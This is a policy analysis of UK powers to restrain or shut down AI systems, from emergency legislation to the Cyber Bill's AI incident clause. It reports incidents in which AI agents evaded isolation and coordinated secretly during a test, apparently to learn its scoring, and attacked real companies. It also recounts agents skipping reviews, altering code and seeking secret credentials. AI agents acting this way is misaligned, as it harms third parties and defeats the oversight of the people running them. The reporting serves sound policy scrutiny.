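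The National Security and Investment Act is unusual in covering conduct abroad by any person "carrying on business in the United Kingdom", which would include the large American developers. If a developer disobeyed, ministers could fine its British subsidiaries or seize its assets in the UK. These penalties would influence the company's decisions, but if it refused to stop training a model in Texas, no British official could make anyone there turn it off.

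Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, are the hardest to control, because an order to the developer does not stop people who already have a copy from using it. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies with little or no business in Britain. Parliament could make possession of a particular model a crime, as it has with the image generators, but the police would have to find copies on private computers, and people abroad could still use theirs.

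Britain has some limited power over open-weight models. The largest need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so people who want to run many copies usually rent machines. Some of those machines are in British data centres. Websites where people share model files may also count as user-to-user services under the Online Safety Act, because one user uploads content that others can find. Ofcom could act if such a site failed in its duties over illegal models, but capable, lawful models would remain available, as would copies on foreign sites that ignored Ofcom.

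### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds and what it can require | Speed and checks | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Network and communications providers; suspend or restrict service | Hours; no prior approval, objections come afterwards | May not cover AI companies or data centres |
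| National security notice, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Necessary for national security | Telecommunications operators in the UK; take specified steps | Days or longer; a judge must approve and the company can ask for a review | Foreign developers may argue that they are not in the UK |
| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | Danger to electricity installations or supplies | Electricity companies; disconnect a site | Hours or days; ministers must consult the company | Useless unless the emergency affects electricity; generators keep running |
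| Energy Act 1976, section 2 | Order in Council for a fuel or electricity emergency | Businesses using electricity; stop using it for a stated purpose | Days; Parliament must approve the Order within 28 days | Same need for an energy emergency |
| Online Safety Act 2023 orders | Continuing breach of the Act | Payment companies, search engines, internet providers, app stores; withdraw support or block access | Days if urgent, otherwise months; a court decides | Some chatbots are exempt; duties concern content |
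| National Security and Investment Act 2021 orders | Change of control and a national security risk | Parties to a deal; accept conditions, stop or unwind it | Interim orders at once, final orders within months; court challenge | No power over a company whose owners stay the same |
| Export controls | Technology on the control list, or a customer suspected of weapons use | Exporters in the UK; get a licence | Immediate for items already on the list; weeks or months to add one | Does not affect models already here or already public |
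| Criminal law | Evidence that someone has committed an offence | Suspects and their equipment; arrest and seizure | Often the same day; warrants and trials | An agent's act may have no guilty person behind it |
| Health and safety prohibition notice | Risk of serious personal injury | The employer in charge; stop the activity | Immediate; appeal to a tribunal | Inspectors lack AI expertise and the power may not stretch to software |
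| Injunction | A legal wrong, or strong evidence that one is imminent | Anyone the court can reach; do or stop something | Hours; a judge decides | General warnings are not enough |
| Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 | Risk from a tangible product | Makers and sellers; meet safety rules | Months; consultation and regulations | Leaves out models that people use online |

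## Emergency Acts passed in days, and the case for granting powers in advance

Parliament could also pass a new law during an AI emergency. The AI minister said in March 2026 that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, and there is precedent for this. The European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020, which put the Brexit trade deal into British law, passed both Houses on 30 December 2020, a day after ministers published the bill, according to the House of Lords Library.

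Parliament was quicker still in 1972, after the High Court ruled that the army in Northern Ireland had no legal power to arrest or search people. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, describes this in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009). The judgment came out around midday, and by three o'clock the Attorney General had promised legislation that day. Parliament changed the law before most members could read the 30-page judgment, which was still arriving in instalments by telex.

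### What Parliament skips

A fast-tracked bill goes through the same stages as any other but with much less time between them. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists the usual gaps, which add up to roughly ten weeks. In the Commons, the government can remove them by winning a vote on a timetable. In the Lords, a rule dating from 1715 forbids taking two stages of a bill on one day, so peers must agree to suspend it, which they usually do. Eric Metcalfe of the legal charity JUSTICE told the Constitution Committee that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years when Parliament had refused a government's request to hurry.

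People outside Parliament use those gaps to read a bill and point out its mistakes. The Clerk of the House of Commons told the committee that in the most extreme cases their ability to comment was "in practice non-existent". The committees that check bills for excessive ministerial powers may also report too late. Officials have less time to draft, and the government may be tempted to add measures that aren't urgent.

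It is harder to show that speed produces bad law. The Law Society called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but when the committee asked for Acts that had proved redundant or unworkable, the society's witness could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. The committee still recommended that ministers explain why each part of a fast-tracked bill was urgent and whether existing law would be enough. It also said that such Acts should normally have a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Parliament renews or replaces it, and that Parliament should review them within two years. Ministers agreed to justify their haste but kept the right to decide on sunset clauses case by case.

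### Phone and internet records, 2014

In April 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom and when. The coalition government waited three months before declaring that Britain needed emergency legislation to keep the records, according to Liberties (2015). The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill passed all its Commons stages on 15 July and became law on 17 July. The Act let ministers order companies to keep the records for up to 12 months. Its main safeguard was an expiry date of 31 December 2016.

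The Constitution Committee, quoted in Statewatch's *UK*, was concerned by the contrast between the time the government had taken to consider its response and the time it gave Parliament. Two MPs, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Tom Watson, took the government to court and won on 17 July 2015, exactly a year after the Act became law. The High Court held in *Davis & Ors, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2015) that the retention power was inconsistent with EU law, partly because the Act lacked clear and precise rules on who could see the records and why.

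The Act stayed in force after the High Court ruled against it. The EU court supported the High Court's ruling on 21 December 2016, days before the Act expired, and the Court of Appeal gave its final judgment in January 2018, according to Open Rights Group's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Watson & Others*. By then the sunset clause had made Parliament return to the subject, but Parliament had given ministers a similar power with no expiry date in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

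An AI law passed in a crisis could easily have the same kind of flaw, since it would probably give ministers power over technology companies and their customers' data. Since Brexit, judges can rarely set aside an Act for breaching EU law, so they would find the flaw harder to correct. David Miers, a law professor, told the committee that governments should not fast-track a bill on a predictable problem. Ministers would struggle to say that the need for an AI law had surprised them, because Labour promised one in 2024.

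### The Coronavirus Act 2020

Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill, which was far longer than the data Act, on 19 March 2020, and it cleared the Lords and became law on 25 March. Among other things, it allowed officials to detain people who might be infectious and ministers to ban gatherings, and made it easier for retired health workers to return to work. The Constitution Committee accepted that the pandemic was an "exceptional circumstance" that justified passing such significant measures so quickly.

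The Act had better safeguards than most fast-tracked laws. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, ministers had to report on them every two months, and MPs could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Most of these powers were no longer in force by the end of March 2022.

Officials could produce so long a bill in time because they adapted a pandemic flu bill they had drafted after a government exercise in 2016. But early drafting did not ensure that the people enforcing the Act understood it. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong, because the police had used a power over potentially infectious people against people who showed no sign of being infectious. A police officer can at least recognise a public gathering, whereas an official ordering a cloud company to isolate a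 customer's AI agents would be using an unfamiliar power on an unfamiliar subject.

### The blast furnaces, 2025

The closest model for an AI shutdown law is the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which was passed to keep blast furnaces running. In April 2025 the government feared that Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, would close its furnaces in Scunthorpe. Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April. They published the bill less than two hours before the debates, which took under three hours in the Commons and under four in the Lords, according to Ghazi's *Anything but Ironclad*. The bill became law the same day.

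The full text is in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025). The Secretary of State can act if it appears that a steelmaker has stopped using certain equipment in England, or might stop, and if the minister considers it in the public interest to keep the equipment running. The Act then allows the minister to:

- order the company and its managers to use the equipment in a particular way, sign contracts, make payments or hand over information
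- do anything the company itself could do, if it disobeys or seems likely to, including entering the site by force
- recover the cost from the company or its corporate group
- ask the High Court for an injunction

Disobeying a direction can bring two years in prison, compared with three months under emergency regulations. Anyone who obeys is protected from being sued for it.

The Act has no expiry date and does not require ministers to report to Parliament. Hansard's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025) records that Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative, proposed ending the power to give notices after a year. Other peers wanted six-monthly reports or regular debates. They did not press these ideas to a vote, after a minister promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks and hold a fuller debate before October. Baroness Laing, a member of the Constitution Committee,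 complained that the government had not answered two of the committee's standard questions about fast-tracked bills, according to Hansard. The Lords committee that checks ministerial powers reported on 7 May, 25 days after the Act became law, according to the list of papers in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025).

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had told MPs that he did not want the powers for a minute longer than necessary. The directions were still in force in February 2026, and the government had spent about £370 million on raw materials, wages and other running costs, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. Parliament then passed a nationalisation Act, and British Steel entered public ownership on 16 July 2026 (Railway PRO, *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*, 2026). The nationalisation bill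 included a clause repealing the 2025 Act, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*.

Much of the Act's text would work against a data centre if the word "steel" were changed and the purpose reversed. The Act shows that Parliament is willing to give a minister control of a private company in an afternoon. But in the steel case, the government knew which company it needed to control, the furnaces could not be moved from Scunthorpe, and the staff already knew how to run them.

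### What a one-day Act could do about software

Officials have prepared emergency laws in secret before. In 1969 the home secretary, James Callaghan, commissioned draft legislation in case the crisis in Northern Ireland worsened. The government's chief legal drafter also wrote a handbook called *The Passage of Bills with Unusual Expedition*. Sir John Chilcot, a former senior civil servant, told the Constitution Committee that the draft and the handbook proved very important four years later.

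Nobody outside government knows whether a similar AI bill exists. The public evidence, from the science minister's denial in February 2025 to the lapsed work on compulsory testing, gives little reason to think so. Officials could borrow from the steel Act and from Alex Sobel's last-resort clause, but they would still have to settle questions that ministers have avoided since 2024. The steel Act defines a steel company in one line, as a business that "consists of or includes the manufacture of steel". Someone drafting an AI bill overnight would need to define an AI system and decide whether the minister's orders should go to its developer, the customer running it or the owner of the building it runs in.

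Even a perfectly drafted bill may come too late if it takes a day to pass. At the pace GPT-6.2 Astra set on AISI's hardened network, an attack that began in the morning could succeed around the time the Lords gave a one-day bill its third reading. Once agents control login details for another cloud company, they could start copies there within minutes. Members of both Houses would also have to reach Westminster, perhaps while transport or communications were failing.

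Emergency regulations would take only hours to make, so an Act would be more useful a few weeks later, when the regulations were about to lapse. The Act could keep an order in force without monthly renewal and carry heavier penalties. But even hours are slow when dealing with software, and only an operator who already had the permission and the means to disconnect a customer could respond in minutes.

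An Act passed on the day of an emergency would not make up for missing equipment and contact points, and neither would emergency regulations. If Parliament passed a law at noon requiring every large data centre to be able to isolate one customer's machines, most would be no better able to do it by midnight.

### The case for acting in calm times

Parliament could instead grant a power in advance that ministers could use only once certain conditions were met. This would leave time for a proper debate, in which data centre operators could explain which orders they could carry out and hospitals could warn MPs which services would fail if the data centres shut down. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 benefited from such scrutiny. An early draft counted threats to the country's political, administrative or economic stability as emergencies, and ministers removed that part after a committee of both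 Houses objected.

Clive Walker, a specialist in terrorism law, made a similar argument to the Constitution Committee about terrorism bills. He said Parliament should demand drafts well before the government launched them "in circumstances too fraught to allow proper scrutiny". The Home Office had drawn up contingency plans in 1973, a year before Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, and Walker objected only that it had kept them secret. Ministers could follow his advice on AI by publishing a draft bill without asking Parliament to pass it. That would settle many of the definitions but would not oblige any company to prepare.

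When Parliament has time, it can also set narrower conditions for using a power. These are easy to leave out when ministers want the power the same day. The steel Act depends largely on what "appears" to the Secretary of State and what the minister considers in the public interest. A law written in advance could require written advice from AISI, a stated level of harm and a finding that milder measures would fail. It could also let a judge confirm or cancel an order within a day or two.

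Preparation is the best reason to legislate early. A standing law could require secure contact points and regular exercises, and the exercises would expose faults before a real emergency. Training might have prevented mistakes like the wrongful coronavirus charges.

Granting powers in advance would also make expiry dates easier to design. The 2025 steel Act had none, while the 2026 nationalisation Act, which peers had weeks to examine, has a sunset clause that Parliament can extend only two years at a time, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief.

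### The case against, and the replies

The most familiar worry is overreach, because every later government can use a power once it is law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament passed an anti-terrorism Act that let ministers freeze assets. In 2008 ministers made an order under it against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, and JUSTICE told the Constitution Committee that the order also froze assets of Iceland's government. A shutdown power over AI might similarly be used against a company in a trade dispute or a chatbot that embarrassed ministers.

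That 2001 Act was itself rushed through in a month, so it supports acting before a crisis at least as well as it supports the objection. A narrow AI power would also give ministers less reason to use emergency regulations, which are far broader. This reply depends on Parliament keeping the trigger narrow. The objection would apply in full to a clause that applied whenever a minister thought AI might threaten the public interest.

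The danger of a narrow trigger is that Parliament may describe the wrong emergency. Walker criticised the 1974 Act for covering only Irish terrorism. After the Omagh bombing in 1998, Parliament took two days to pass a law letting courts hear a senior police officer's opinion that a suspect belonged to a banned group. Prosecutors later found no case in which anyone had relied on it. MPs who drafted an AI law around chatbots might have missed autonomous agents, and Sobel's clause did not cover models still in training.

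Parliament could reduce this risk by defining the trigger by its effects, such as the loss of hospital systems, and by letting ministers update technical definitions through regulations. The 2004 Act would remain available for anything the new law missed. But a broader law brings back some of the risk of overreach, and no wording avoids both problems. I expect a slightly too narrow law would do less harm than a slightly too broad one, because ministers could fall back on the 2004 Act, while people subject to an excessive power might have no fallback.

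Brice Dickson, a human rights lawyer in Belfast, gave the best evidence that exceptional powers become normal. Parliament passed the 1974 Act after the Birmingham and Guildford pub bombings, with powers that would lapse after six months unless renewed. Parliament kept renewing them, and many moved into the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. Dickson said the renewal debates were short and gave MPs little evidence of how the police had used the powers. Lord Baker, a former home secretary, thought the debates valuable but acknowledged that Parliament always approved renewal. If ministers held a shutdown power for years, they might come to see it as an ordinary tool of AI policy.

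This history weakens the case for expiry dates more than the case for legislating early, because the 1974 Act was an emergency law with a very short expiry date. A minister who can warn of the next attack can easily win a vote to renew. A better safeguard would be an independent review before each renewal, covering every use of the power and whether ordinary law would have been enough, as Dickson suggested for emergency legislation. Parliament could also require a new Act to renew the power, rather than a single vote.

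Expiry creates problems for AI, however. Companies will not spend heavily on isolation equipment if the duty to have it may vanish in two years, and a power could lapse shortly before ministers needed it. Parliament could deal with this by making the duties to install equipment, keep a contact point and hold exercises permanent, since they give ministers no control over what a company does with its models. The power to order a shutdown could still expire unless Parliament passed it again.

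## Incidents, a new government and the AI incident clause, July to November 2026

The Lords held their first full debate on the Cyber Bill on 14 July 2026. A minister said the existing regulations, which the Bill amends, were deliberately precise in scope because "we regulate only where we must", according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Senior lawmakers were already complaining that the Bill did not deal effectively with AI, as MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported. On 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had finished a three-day attack on another company, which did not disclose it until 16 July.

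### Agents that attacked real targets

The company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

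OpenAI called the incident "the most severe activity of this kind" that it had found in its models, and attributed it to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a summary of the year's incidents by the law firm Dickinson Wright. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible only for its own research, so neither Britain's short bill nor Alex Sobel's last-resort clause would clearly have applied to it.

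The attack also showed that a developer may know little about what its own agents are doing. OpenAI's technical report in August said the company had concluded only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, that its agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then checked its own agents and found similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

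The evidence for some other cases is weaker. In May an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. Anyone could have chosen those names, and by November OpenAI had said only that it was investigating. Dickinson Wright also lists an Australian government website containing health information, attempted hacks of two US government bodies and more than 16,500 scans of United Nations systems. A scan looks for weaknesses and may do no damage.

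None of these incidents is known to have disabled an essential service in Britain. But the developers had lost track of their agents for days, in at least one case for so long that the victim announced the attack first. A law requiring companies to explain such failures was therefore an obvious response. The danger had also become harder to dismiss as a campaigner's fear after more than 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter warning that attacks organised by AI would become more widespread within months.

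### Responsibility for AI under Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AISI and introduced the Cyber Bill. AISI, which tests frontier models, moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The Bill went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Mondaq.

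After the move, AISI's warnings could more easily reach the ministers who might have to act on them, because the Cabinet Office is responsible for the Civil Contingencies Act and for reviews of company takeovers. But the move also brought AISI closer to the centre of politics, from which Peter Kyle had wanted to distance it.

Under the new arrangement, the Cabinet Office issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the culture department. On 30 November Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers that he would chair. Its job was to get the benefits of AI while managing it safely, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee gave ministers one place to settle disagreements over AI policy, about four months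 after Burnham took over.

### What peers wanted to add

The Cyber Bill was in the Lords throughout these changes. Peers first considered amendments in Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber and does not vote, so its members mostly use amendments to question ministers. Several of those in UK Parliament's list of 26 August concerned AI or would have given AISI a legal role:

- Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service, which already covered online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. They wanted to find out whether the definition included chatbots and agents.
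- Lord Tarassenko wanted digital service providers that relied on AI to follow guidance from AISI as well as from the Information Commission, the data protection regulator.
- Kidron also wanted AISI or the Information Commission to be able to bring a small digital company into the scheme if it posed a risk out of proportion to its size.
- Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed that AISI could ask a digital service provider for a further report after an incident.

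Only the first of these would have placed duties on AI companies as a class. Their main duties would have been to protect their own computer systems and report serious incidents affecting them. Those duties would have been poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack, because the computers under attack belonged to Hugging Face. The first would also not have required a developer to submit a model to AISI.

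Tarassenko's amendment was a small step towards the statutory footing that Labour had promised. It would have given AISI's advice legal weight with the companies using AI, but AISI would still have had no right to examine any model. He then tabled three amendments on AISI's statutory powers, which Mondaq linked to the Hugging Face attack. They were a modest substitute for his private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body.

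In early September Baroness Lloyd, for the government, refused to bring AI developers into the Bill. This was consistent with the July argument for a precise scope. There was also a practical case for it, because the Bill makes existing regulators supervise organisations in sectors they know, and none of them had the staff to supervise a frontier laboratory. Ministers were willing to lengthen the Bill in other ways, however, and had put forward 64 amendments. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had put forward 48, complained that the government's changes would create a parallel scheme for high-risk vendors and could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

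Other peers thought the Bill missed most of the economy. Lord Birt wanted it to include software and platform companies and create a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding new sectors as threats emerged. Holmes supported him, but the government rejected a single regulator. Clement-Jones's call for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI did not persuade ministers either. According to the industry view in Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, those powers would have solved only half the problem because Britain would still depend on foreign technology.

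### From Narayan's warning to the clause

In a speech on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, warned of a major cyberattack on Britain and called for more action on unauthorised activity by AI agents (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). Until then, the government had talked about people using AI to attack Britain, not about agents attacking without instructions.

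A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled the AI incident clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's stated purpose was to help ministers understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and regulations would follow consultation with industry.

The clause covers less than the phrase "AI incident" suggests. Miller's LBC opinion article *Cyber security* describes it as a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. It would clearly apply if an agent broke out of a test and damaged a power company's systems. It probably would not apply if a criminal told a chatbot to write software for the same attack, because nobody would have lost control of an AI agent. Sobel's clause would have covered both cases, because it applied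 if an AI system had contributed to an incident.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an UnHerd article that opposes the clause, lists powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If regulations put all of this into effect, the scheme would resemble accident investigation more than licensing. Ministers could demand after an incident some of the access that AISI gets only by consent. They would not gain a right to test a model before release, which was the main duty in the short bill, or to order a shutdown, which was the purpose of Sobel's clause.

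Accident investigation can still prevent harm. If ministers had held this power over OpenAI in July, they could have asked how 1,200 agents exchanged messages, how long the company took to notice and whether other laboratories ran tests the same way. Instead, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to publish and whom it allowed to investigate.

The promised consultation on the regulations gives companies a chance to influence how much information they must hand over, how quickly, and what penalties they face if they refuse. The new scheme may have no practical effect until ministers make the regulations.

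Sanctions under the clause would punish a failure to cooperate. On 1 October, US senators from both parties announced a bill that would go further, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Dickinson Wright says it could make the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them liable, in civil and criminal law, when those agents hack something. In Britain, a developer commits no hacking offence without knowledge or intent, and the incident clause does not change that. A company that cooperated fully with an investigation could pay nothing, and the victim would have to sue.

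### Whether it reaches AI companies anywhere

Smith wrote that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Ministers had spent months describing the Bill as a targeted law for essential services and some digital ones. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Smith was mainly describing where a company covered by the law can be based, and ministers were describing what it has to do to be covered.

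Smith is probably right about location. Some of the organisations the Bill regulates could be based abroad, and clause 30 would let ministers make them appoint a UK representative. But a laboratory in California with no connection to a regulated British service would have a strong argument that the Bill did not apply to it.

Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both come within the Bill through its rules on critical suppliers. They could, but a regulator would first have to designate the developer as a critical supplier, and could do so only if disruption was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. An electricity company's use of a chatbot to draft letters would not meet that test. The UK government factsheet on supply chains describes the power as one for "the most important suppliers".

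The threshold may be lower than ministers suggest. In August Lord Ravensdale tabled an amendment to stop regulators designating a supplier solely because it served one essential operator or public authority. The amendment would probably be unnecessary if the Bill already prevented this. A developer whose agents ran the control room of a single large power company might therefore be designated, even if no other British company used them.

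The factsheet also describes a less direct route. Ministers plan regulations that will make essential services manage supplier risks, for instance through contracts, security checks and continuity plans. A hospital trust might then insist that an AI company report any misbehaviour by its AI agents, whether or not a regulator had designated the company. A large developer could refuse the terms and lose the customer. One leading AI company's updated commercial terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright, so hospitals would have a weak negotiating position.

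The clause probably applies to a foreign developer if its agents cause trouble for a regulated British service or if a regulator has designated the developer as a critical supplier. It probably does not apply if the agents attack a foreign company with no effect on Britain. On that reading, the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered the clause, although Miller says people widely see the attack as the reason for the clause. A lawyer could argue that Hugging Face provides a cloud service in Britain, but the argument would depend on what the company sold there and how large it was.

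Ministers could later use regulations under Part 3 to add AI services as a sector, so a future government might be able to bring AI developers into the scheme without the separate law that Labour promised. It would have to persuade Parliament that AI services were essential. The regulations could deal only with the security of computer systems, so they would not provide a basis for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

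### A week's notice in the Lords

Smith objected mainly to the procedure. The government had introduced the clause at what she called the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be "the only real chance" to examine it in either House.

Peers had seven days to read the clause before that debate. The Commons committee that went through the Bill line by line had finished months earlier, so it could not take evidence on the clause. Neither developers nor the regulators who might have to use the power had a formal opportunity to point out drafting mistakes. Ministers could have tabled the clause in September, when peers raised the same subject and Lloyd turned them down.

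But MPs did get to debate the Bill again, with the AI clause in it, on a Tuesday in late November, about a month after the Lords. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told them that AI was "putting a booster rocket" under the threat from criminals and hostile states. According to Miller, when she then asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her.

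His answer supports Smith's complaint better than the timetable does. A minister who understood the clause could have described an AI agent at a data centre deleting customers' files, or one at a water company shutting down pumps it was supposed to monitor. If he had been unsure whether these counted, the companies that had to comply would be too. The consultation on regulations may settle what counts, but MPs will have less influence over the details than they would have had in committee.

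The government used the later stages to meet one earlier objection. In June Sir Iain Duncan Smith had failed to stop British authorities sharing cyber information with countries that do not hold fair trials. On 19 October, the day it tabled the AI clause, the government proposed to limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the proposal, Britain could still send the results of an AI investigation to the United States, where officials would have more power than British officials over most developers.

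### Near misses

Miller, the chief technology officer of HelmGuard, thinks the clause applies too late. His company began monitoring its own AI agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software without approval. One tried to get secret login details from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. This behaviour occurred 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person checking only the result would almost certainly have missed it.

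The Bill would not require a company to report such an event, because no incident occurred. Miller argues that near misses are the early warning with AI agents. He also points out that a business "can't lose oversight you never had". A company that left its agents unsupervised might claim that it had lost nothing, while a more careful company that noticed a failure would have to explain it. As a security specialist, Miller has a professional interest in more monitoring, but he has identified a real weakness in the wording. If the clause allows it, ministers could correct this by stating in the regulations that failing to supervise an agent counts as a loss of oversight.

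Miller's account of near misses does not hold for every company. The Bill's general definition of an incident covers events "capable of having" an adverse effect on systems, and its definition of a data centre incident included events that could have had a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought this too wide and tabled amendments in August to limit reporting to events with actual or likely effects. Under the wording she wanted to change, an agent's near-takeover of a large data centre might have to be reported even if someone stopped it in time, but a similar near miss at an ordinary software company would not.

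If agents at other companies behave like HelmGuard's, requiring every business to report every near miss would produce reports of events as minor as a skipped review, which would be of little interest to a regulator. A narrower duty might cover only attempts to get login details, disable monitoring or reach systems outside the agent's task. It could apply first to frontier developers, who run the most capable agents and have the staff to check them. The clause leaves this to the companies, and the Hugging Face agents went unnoticed for days at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world.

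### Whether the clause would delay new models

Smith also fears that regulation will slow Britain's access to the best models. She cites a vulnerability discovered that week in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. Someone found it with OpenAI's tools, and British companies without equally good tools would be slower to find the next one. Britain depends on foreign-owned companies for nearly all its frontier models.

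Her figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that compared model releases in the UK and the EU with those in the United States. It found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of models in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU.

The 7 per cent alone does not establish the cause of the delays, though Smith presents it as evidence of "regulatory friction". Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so such a law cannot have caused them. Developers might have been worried about data protection or online safety rules, or might have launched at home first. The American government has also caused delays, as when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. The percentage does not distinguish a model that arrives a week late from one that never arrives, a difference that matters a great deal to a hospital's security team.

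The gap between the UK and the EU is more informative. The EU has the AI Act and strict competition rules for large technology companies, and its share was four percentage points higher. Even if those laws caused the whole difference, they affected about one release in 25. That is a real drawback, especially if the delayed models were the most capable, but a small one for rules much heavier than anything in the Cyber Bill.

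The clause should cause less delay than a testing law would, because it applies after something has gone wrong and developers can release models without approval. But a developer that feared having to open its systems to British officials might keep its agents away from British power companies and hospitals, or offer them a weaker version. Clear limits on what ministers can demand and protection for trade secrets would reduce that risk more than dropping the clause would.

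### The Bill at the start of December

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, said some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed a cyberattack. Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that it had lost customers' data, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not finished their work, and the government did not name the tools or the attackers.

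The Cyber Bill would have done little about this attack, because it did not cover government services as such and so placed no duties on the department. The incident clause would probably not have applied either, unless the attacker turned out to be an AI agent that had escaped its operator's control. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The NCSC said the tools exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Most of these attacks involved people using AI on purpose, which the Bill's ordinary security duties address better than its AI clause.

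The government responded by promising another amendment to the Bill, committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The amendment would not itself bring departments under the rules, so a department that loses its systems in the meantime will not have broken the Act. Downing Street's account of Burnham's evidence said that the government "will pass" the Bill, which confirms that Parliament had not finished with it. IT Pro still called it "upcoming" on 1 December.

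The Bill had almost certainly not become law by Friday 4 December, so ministers could not yet use either the AI incident clause or the Part 4 power to give directions. To meet that date, they would have had to table the new amendment, get both Houses to agree to it and obtain Royal Assent within four days of Burnham's appearance. Parliament can move that fast, but the government had announced no such timetable.

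## Proposals for an AI safety bill and the government's position, September to December 2026

In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for the separate AI law that ministers had left out of the King's Speech. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted it to protect people whenever a business or public body uses AI. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) wanted it to control the companies building the most capable models, which is closer to what Labour promised in 2024. Ministers owe each committee a written reply, normally within two months, but they can reject every recommendation.

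### The human rights committee's bill

Alex Sobel, who proposed the last-resort clause in June, chairs the human rights committee, which has six MPs and six peers. The committee opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, is mostly about harms that people already suffer. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found the law "patchy and confused". No single body coordinates the regulators, and large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to prevent harm.

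The committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, with strong sanctions and bans on the most dangerous uses. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties on developers and a ban on emotion inference, the use of software to detect people's feelings. The regulator would oversee the entire AI supply chain, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It could test systems before they went on the market and withdraw risky ones, according to *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis for businesses by Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) of the law firm Brabners.

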